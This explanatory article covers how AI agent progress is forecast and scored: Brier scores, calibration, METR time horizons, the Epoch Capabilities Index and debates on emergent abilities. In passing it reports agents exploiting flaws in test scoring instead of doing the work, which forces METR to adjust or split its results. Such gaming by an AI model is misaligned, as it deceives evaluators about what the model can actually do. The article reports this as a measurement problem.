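# Can the pace of AI agents be predicted? Trend lines, surprises and the records of named forecasters

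## What does it mean to predict AI progress, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasting AI progress means stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and how they will affect society, preferably with a date and a number. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to shape, describes four plausible paths to 2030, in which AI progress could plateau near its present level, slow down, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. The range of plausible outcomes should be narrower over months or a few years. Since late 2024, hundreds of people, many of them worried about AI safety, have put short-range forecasts in writing, and some of those forecasts have come due and can now be checked.

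### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

An AI agent is any AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line, with little or no human supervision. For example, a user with a presentation open might type, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A chatbot can explain which menu to open, while an agent finds the two slides, selects them, copies and pastes them, and checks that two new slides have appeared.

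A language model only produces text, so it cannot do this alone. The software that gives it tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. For the slide task, the scaffold passes the model the request and a view of the screen. The model writes a few lines of Python to move the mouse or press keys, the scaffold runs them, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the task is finished.

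The slide request comes from OSWorld, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks on which researchers score systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed its 361 tasks and found that most would take a person only a few minutes. Each task has its own script that checks the final state of the computer, such as whether the two extra slides are there, but doesn't check the steps the agent took. The score is the percentage of tasks that pass. OSWorld came out in April 2024, and the *OSWorld* project page reports that people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's copy of the official results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system of any kind at 90.2%.

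Much of that rise is surely real. Still, the score belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and systems that can run code do considerably better on OSWorld than systems that only click. The test has also moved. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, and the OSWorld team rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025, so some of the apparent progress may come from repairs to the exam. Anyone who forecasts a benchmark score is forecasting the benchmark's upkeep too. (Another common yardstick, the time horizon, gives the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.)

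### Capability, use and consequences

AI forecasts can be about capability, which benchmark scores measure, about how many people use AI systems or pay for them, or about the effects on jobs, security or public opinion. Forecasters do better on some of these than on others, and asking only whether someone "got AI right" can hide the difference.

According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 421 people answered a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, forecasting where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, the median forecast for the best score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. (A group's median is its middle answer. One person's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall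 above or below.)

The same people were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. So they predicted what the models could do accurately but underestimated demand by almost half. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took the survey, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Use of AI also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50% of the population uses AI in some countries and probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the capabilities of the best models can hardly explain differences that large.

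The consequences of AI can be hard to predict even for someone who knows how much it will be used. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been around 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Revenue grew almost fivefold in the same year, so a forecaster who knew that figure in advance would, if anything, have had more reason to overestimate public worry. The poll is a crude measure of concern about AI, but other consequences are also hard to infer from capability or sales, so some researchers ask about them directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put questions about the US economy to five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies.

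### The forms a forecast takes

A forecast of an event that either happens or does not is naturally stated as a probability. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and the median answer was 60%. OpenAI did raise it, but a single outcome cannot show whether 60% was right. Unless a forecast is 0% or 100%, one event cannot refute it, so probabilities have to be checked across many forecasts.

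A careful forecaster predicts a quantity by giving a median and an interval, such as "a score of 75% at the end of next year, with an 80% interval from 65% to 85%". The forecaster expects an 80% interval to contain the true value eight times in ten. The distance between the median and the true value is the size of the miss. Readers need the interval to judge whether a miss of eight points is embarrassing or ordinary, because it shows how much uncertainty the forecaster admitted to beforehand.

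A written scenario is a forecast in the form of a dated story. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, co-written by Eli Lifland, in which the automation of AI research sets off a surge in capabilities. Readers can check whether events are happening in the predicted order and at the predicted speed, and they can see assumptions about causes that a single number would hide. Scenarios are hard to score, though, because they contain so many details. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. A critic can usually find a miss, the author can reply that the detail wasn't meant as a prediction, and both may have a point.

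The last kind of forecast is the offhand remark, made in an interview or a post. "Agents will soon do most office work" can't be checked because it gives no date and no threshold. Some remarks do give both. Epoch AI's analyst recalls writing in May 2025 that the top FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and now calls that forecast wrong. But the remark gave no probability, so we can't tell how large the mistake was. Someone who was 55% sure made a much smaller mistake than someone who was 95% sure.

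### Scoring a probability

The usual score for probability forecasts comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather, so he wanted a score they could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed.

In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models forecast, also uses, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

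(*f* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster, Maria, gives a 70% chance that some agent will pass a certain test by June. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if one does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. Her overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

Suppose that 70% really is the right probability. These are her scores for four different things she might say:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score, true chance 70% |
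|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Whatever the true probability *p*, Maria does best by forecasting honestly, because if she states *f*, her expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which she cannot change. The first term is zero only when she states *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

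Many sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a public forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, where higher is better. A forecaster who honestly gives a die about a 17% chance of landing on six would score 0.72 on average, but could raise that to 0.80 by exaggerating and saying 5%.

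Metaculus uses scores derived from the logarithm of the probability. These are also proper, but they penalize false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 when right and loses 2.3 when wrong. On the Brier score, the same move worsens the score by less than 0.02 when wrong. The choice of rule can therefore change how the same forecasters rank, if some of them tend to give extreme probabilities.

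We still can't learn much from the score on one question. Maria's 0.49 could come from bad judgment, or from good judgment followed by an outcome that had a 30% chance. Metaculus also warns its users that only the aggregate over many questions is interesting.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Maria is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen, and about 80% of her 80% intervals will contain the true value. If only half of those intervals do, they are too narrow and she is overconfident. If all of them do over a long series, they are too wide.

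It takes many forecasts to judge whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated 80% intervals, there is still about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will contain the true value.

Overconfidence sometimes shows before any outcome is known. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was what percentage of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have given a range of 0 to 100, which would be certain to contain the answer. Carlini (2025) points out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that their ranges were instead so narrow and scattered that any answer would fall outside at least half of them.

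Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A person who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a place where it rains three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Brier argued in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 100%, provided they prove correct. His score reflects both calibration and how close forecasts are to 0 or 100%, which is a good reason to prefer it to a check of calibration only.

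In the AI Digest survey, 87.0% of the 80% intervals for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, contained the true score, while only 57.7% of those for revenue contained the true figure. Respondents may have been well calibrated about coding and overconfident about revenue, but each percentage covers over a hundred people's forecasts of a single outcome, so one surprising year for sales could make half the intervals miss. Judging whether any one respondent is calibrated would require that person's answers to many questions.

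### Resolution

A forecast can be scored only after someone rules on what happened. That ruling is called the resolution, and forecasters try to agree in advance on who will make it and from which source. The answer to "Will agents use computers as well as people do by the end of 2026?" can depend on the benchmark. On OSWorld, the answer was already yes by August, but the same team has built a harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Even "80% on OSWorld 2.0" is ambiguous, because Epoch AI charts the share of tasks that an agent completes in full, while the public leaderboard also gives the average share of checkpoints that it passes within each task. An agent that nearly finished every task but completed none would score zero on the first measure and very high on the second.

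Even a carefully worded question can be hard to score. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, leaving the question without an answer. The best OSWorld score for the end of 2025 was first recorded as 66.3% and later as 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%. On FrontierMath, respondents saw a starting score of roughly 25% for OpenAI's o3 model, from OpenAI's own tests, but the final figure came from Epoch AI, whose highest result for the same model was 18.7%.

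A forecast also needs a fixed date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to register predictions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (the factor by which AI tools speed up human work), so that nobody can quietly improve them later. Many forecasts for 2026 close on 31 December, so any score before then is provisional and means little without its date.

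### Baselines

Whether a Brier score of 0.20 is good depends on how it compares with a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could follow with no insight. The simplest baseline is to forecast 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Metaculus builds this rule into its Baseline score, which gives zero points for a 50% forecast and 100 for a perfect one. An 80% forecast earns 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong.

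Forecasting 50% every time is often too easy to beat. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original version of the score, where lower is better and values are twice today's. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.50, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. A forecaster who scored 0.45 would have done better than the constant 50% forecast but worse than someone who knew only how often it rains.

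For things that grow, the equivalent of the rain frequency is "the trend continues". Many respondents to the AI Digest survey reasoned about revenue this way and assumed it would grow by a factor of two to three each year. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion. But the survey form had shown respondents $4.7 billion, a figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August. Tripling that gives $14.1 billion, which is slightly less accurate than the median forecast. Part of the apparent poor judgment came from this outdated number, though the rule falls far short of actual revenue from either starting point.

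Baselines also matter when two people have answered different questions. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties can average a Brier score of 0.02 without knowing much, while 0.20 may be a good score for an expert who takes on hard questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an adjustment that subtracts each question's estimated difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. ForecastBench ranked its entrants on this adjusted score until March 2026, when it moved to a rescaled version. The adjustment is usually impossible for predictions that a single researcher made in a blog post or an interview, because there is no data from which to estimate their difficulty.

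## How well do trend lines predict what AI agents will be able to do?

Using "the trend continues" as a baseline requires a long-running trend, and most benchmarks don't last long enough to provide one. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which AI systems soon ace a new test and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

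METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, places easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. The trend in its time horizon measure, which uses this scale, has become the one people most often extend to forecast AI agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) combined 66 short software tasks with tasks from two sets of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take a working day or more. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the result.

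METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

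Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and change those scores where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose that *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The agent should then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is half an hour, a quarter of the 50% figure.

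The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

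### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the results with confidence intervals. The table shows some of them, along with two later values.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
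| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | at the edge of what the tasks can measure |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are Timothy B. Lee's readings from METR's chart, published in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR added Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview was still the newest model on the chart in mid-August.

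On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The estimated doubling time depends on where the line starts. METR calculated 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, compared with 89 on the newer set. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had only the older data, estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. A few months later, METR reported 89 days for the two years together, which is shorter than either of his estimates.

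### One starting point and three forecasts

To extend the trend, a forecaster takes a starting horizon *H*, a number of days *t* and a doubling time *d*, and calculates *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and 402 days separate that date from 31 December 2026. Here is what METR's own doubling times imply for the end of the year:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Forecast horizon | Forecast from either end of the starting interval |
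|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.1 | 22 hours | 12 to 50 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 | 45 hours | 24 to 102 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.5 | 122 hours | 65 to 278 hours |

The central forecasts range from a little under three working days to about three working weeks. Every row uses the same starting point, formula and source, so this more than fivefold spread comes entirely from the choice of window. Allowing for uncertainty about the starting value as well widens the range to between 12 and 278 hours.

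The forecasts differ much less over shorter periods. After three months, the fastest line is about 1.5 times as high as the slowest, and that ratio then doubles roughly every 163 days. So even if AI progress follows one of the three lines exactly, a trend line can be quite informative about the next model release but nearly useless about one three years away.

No period is a neutral choice for fitting a trend line. A longer period includes more models, but some may date from when the field was moving at a different pace, while a shorter one captures recent changes but rests on very few points. In March 2025, METR suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, that estimate depended on only six models.

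### How earlier extrapolations turned out

METR's original paper allows a fair test because it fixed a trend before the later models existed. Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it should have grown by a factor of 2.4 in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, from 56 minutes to about 137 minutes on the original tasks. METR measured 289 minutes, more than twice the forecast, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was so wide that it still contained the forecast.

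On the newer tasks, the same extrapolation gives 146 minutes. METR measured 320, with an interval of 170 to 729, so the forecast was just below the interval. A forecaster who accepted the suspected acceleration and used a doubling time of four months would have predicted 285 minutes, which is much closer. This is some evidence for trusting the recent slope, but it covers only one nine-month stretch, and if releases had been slow, the longer doubling time would have predicted better.

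Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, also extended the trend in 2025 and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for full working days by mid-2026. If a full day means an eight-hour task at 50% success, METR's central estimate had passed that mark by February, with Opus 4.6. That result was uncertain because the lower end of the interval was only five hours, but Mythos Preview's value of at least 16 hours makes the forecast look right.

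His forecast was close to the plain baseline, since even a seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5's original 138 minutes, gives almost seven hours by July 2026. The forecast therefore succeeded mostly because the trend held, which is no criticism of him, as many people at the time thought the baseline absurd. The success also applies only to METR's kind of task, and most employers would not say that an agent can work a full day if it fails half of its day-long assignments.

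The three forecasts from Opus 4.5 can be scored only provisionally, as of late November 2026. Opus 4.6 doesn't help to choose between them, because they predicted about seven, eight and nine hours for its release and METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours contains all three. By 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview, the forecasts had reached about 10, 13 and 19 hours. METR's value for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, favours the fastest forecast, but METR's warning applies to values of 16 hours or more.

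A November estimate points to the middle line instead. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. On 20 November the three lines stood at about 19, 36 and 89 hours. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, the middle line, which doubles every 131 days, fits it very well. But Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than by testing agents on tasks that long, so his estimate depends on another trend continuing.

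*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted early in 2026 that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, would by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. The forecast is still open, and METR's January tasks can't be used to settle it, because any slowdown would appear in the range where their results are no longer reliable.

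### The Epoch Capabilities Index is steadier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Because it uses overlapping benchmarks of different difficulty, the series can continue after any one of them becomes too easy. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

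The best score on the index has recently risen at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index and puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These rates can be compared with METR's using a rule of thumb, cited by Naam, that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points every 111 days. The 130-day figure almost exactly matches METR's doubling time since 2023. Over the 402 days of the worked example, the two index rates give results less than three points apart, or a factor of about 1.4 in task length, compared with a factor of more than five between the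 METR windows.

So the index looks like the better basis for a forecast over the next year, though part of its steadiness comes from its units. A forecaster who predicts 161 when the answer is 166 seems to be off by only 3%, but by the same rule of thumb has underestimated task length by half. Both index rates also come from recent periods, while METR's windows reach further back, which leaves more room for its rates to differ.

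The slope of a capability index can change too, at least within one company. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It relied partly on Anthropic's internal index, whose line became about twice as steep around October 2025.

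How steep the line looks depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart with several selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. Outsiders who extend this line have to decide how many of the company's unreleased models to count, usually without seeing them.

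A single score also hides differences that matter for agents. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score of the three models, but Jaeho Lee puts it at 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Its mathematics score is 170. A forecast could get the overall index right and still be several points off for the work someone wants an agent to do.

### Where the time horizon becomes unreliable

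To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. There are too few tasks that the strongest models usually fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other times are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

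*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that one range of task lengths has only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. Most of those tasks are cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which AI companies have their own reasons to train on. The author does not accuse them of training for METR's chart, but progress may be faster on the skills companies train for than on others.

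David Rein, a METR researcher, has warned against reading much into single values. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," he wrote, according to Timothy Lee. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

METR has also had to correct its analysis. On 3 March 2026 it fixed a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the noise in the data. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The worked example uses a value of 320 minutes from before the correction, so its forecasts may all be somewhat too high, but the choice of doubling time affects them much more.

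Cheating causes a different kind of uncertainty. If an agent gets the right score by exploiting a flaw in the test, METR can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. METR reported three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated such runs. A forecast of "the METR time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol" would have had no single correct answer unless it specified the treatment.

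Some critics doubt the human task times on which METR bases its time horizons. Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in those times would change the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the test.

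That result is reassuring about the slope of the trend line. If every human time is too long by the same factor, correcting the times moves all the points down together and leaves the slope unchanged. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, instead of assuming it, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold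 increases.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so the best models crossed almost all of that easy stretch within the periods that give the fastest doubling times. If Fithian is right, part of the recent acceleration came from the scale, and the doubling times of 131 and 89 days are too short for predicting progress on longer tasks. The forecast of 122 hours therefore probably deserves less weight than those of 22 and 45 hours.

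### Real work and the new tasks

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not show what agents can do outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire with little background could do in two hours. Employees who know a project often finish the same work much faster, so a task that METR rates at one hour may take them far less time.

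OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% time horizon on this work was therefore probably below three hours in October, whereas METR had estimated 16 hours or more for a model from early in the year.

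The same figures also show rapid growth. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long. At a success rate of 23%, the length of task they could manage had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. (OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so the comparison is rough.)

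Naam reads OpenAI's data much more pessimistically because he looks at the tasks agents complete 80% of the time. He estimates that these are only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both readings can be right, since agents may be improving quickly at long tasks while still often failing at short ones. The 80% horizon in real work, which matters more for dependability, may not keep pace with the 50% horizon on a benchmark.

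Scores on the Epoch index need the same caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

METR has since extended its tests. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update based on public models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress still looks exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but the models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers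 found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should let METR measure horizons that its January set could not. Forecasters will need results from several generations of models before they can extend a trend for the judgment tasks.

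## When does progress leave its trend line, and can that be foreseen?

Extending a trend means assuming that progress will continue as before, which past data can't guarantee. The best case against predicting the pace of AI starts with Karl Popper's argument that nobody can know a discovery in advance. The practical worries are that abilities may appear without warning in larger models, companies may find new ways of training, the slope may change long before anyone can prove it, AI may speed up AI research, and people may decide to stop.

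### Popper's argument

Popper, a philosopher of science, argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge. Scientific methods cannot predict how knowledge will grow, he wrote, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". That claim about knowledge is close to a point of logic, since anyone who had known in 2021 exactly how to build a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering) would have made the discovery then.

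But a trend line doesn't describe any discovery. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and a forecaster may be able to estimate how much better AI will get without knowing how. Popper himself wrote that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction, and he gave the testing of economic theories as an example.

The rate of progress is easier to predict when many discoveries contribute to it. If a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent advances of similar average size, and the uncertainty about each is as large as the advance itself, the relative uncertainty about the total is 1/√*n*. That is 10% for a hundred advances and 50% for four. Popper's argument therefore matters most when progress depends on one or two big ideas.

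So far, progress has mostly stayed on its trend line. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes how AI companies first scaled up training on next-word prediction, then training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning and longer thinking time. Each method ran into diminishing returns, and each time the companies found another to scale. People who tried to name the missing discovery made less accurate predictions than the trend line did. In 2025, many of them held that agents would stay unreliable until someone solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding agents became good at the end of that year with no visible progress on that problem.

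### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. On simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion parameters scored clearly above chance.

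Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. If an answer has ten parts and only a perfect answer counts, steady improvement on each part looks like this:

| Success on each part | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model's top multiple-choice answer is correct. The curves on arithmetic became smooth when answers received partial credit.

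This debate has ended, and neither side won outright. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models do no better than chance until their prediction error in training falls below a threshold, even when performance is scored on a smooth scale. But Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning a small model on a task can reveal an ability early, in some cases early enough to predict whether a model trained with four times the compute will have it. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so this would give a company that can run the experiment about a year's warning.

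The all-or-nothing effect still matters for agents, because a long task fails if one essential step fails, and users may notice the change all at once. But sudden jumps in ability are mainly a problem for someone forecasting a single test. An index built from dozens of benchmarks smooths out the jumps in individual ones, which is one reason the Epoch Capabilities Index has been so steady.

### What was visible before o3

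The best-known jump of recent years came mainly from a new training method rather than from larger models. Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved at most about 2% of its problems. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. The benchmark was too new to have a trend to extend, so the most natural forecast was a slow climb from 2%.

Part of the jump may have come from how OpenAI tested o3, which produced a higher score than Epoch AI's tests did. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best FrontierMath score at about 10% at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year. On those figures, the rise took most of a year rather than the six weeks it had seemed to take.

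There had also been a warning in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini with charts showing that mathematics scores rose steadily as the model got more reinforcement learning and more time to think. An attentive reader could have expected a large gain on problems with checkable answers, but could hardly have predicted its size or date.

The broader index had already moved by then. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in mid-December, when o1 came out. A forecaster who extended the earlier pace of about eight points a year from May would have expected only 137 by December. That is five points too low, or one doubling of the 80% time horizon by the rule of thumb from the previous section. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 146.8, a gain of 4.5 points in four months. That rate, just under 14 points a year, almost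 exactly matches the trend of the two years since. So the model that caused the sensation was an ordinary step on this index, and any surprise had come earlier, with o1.

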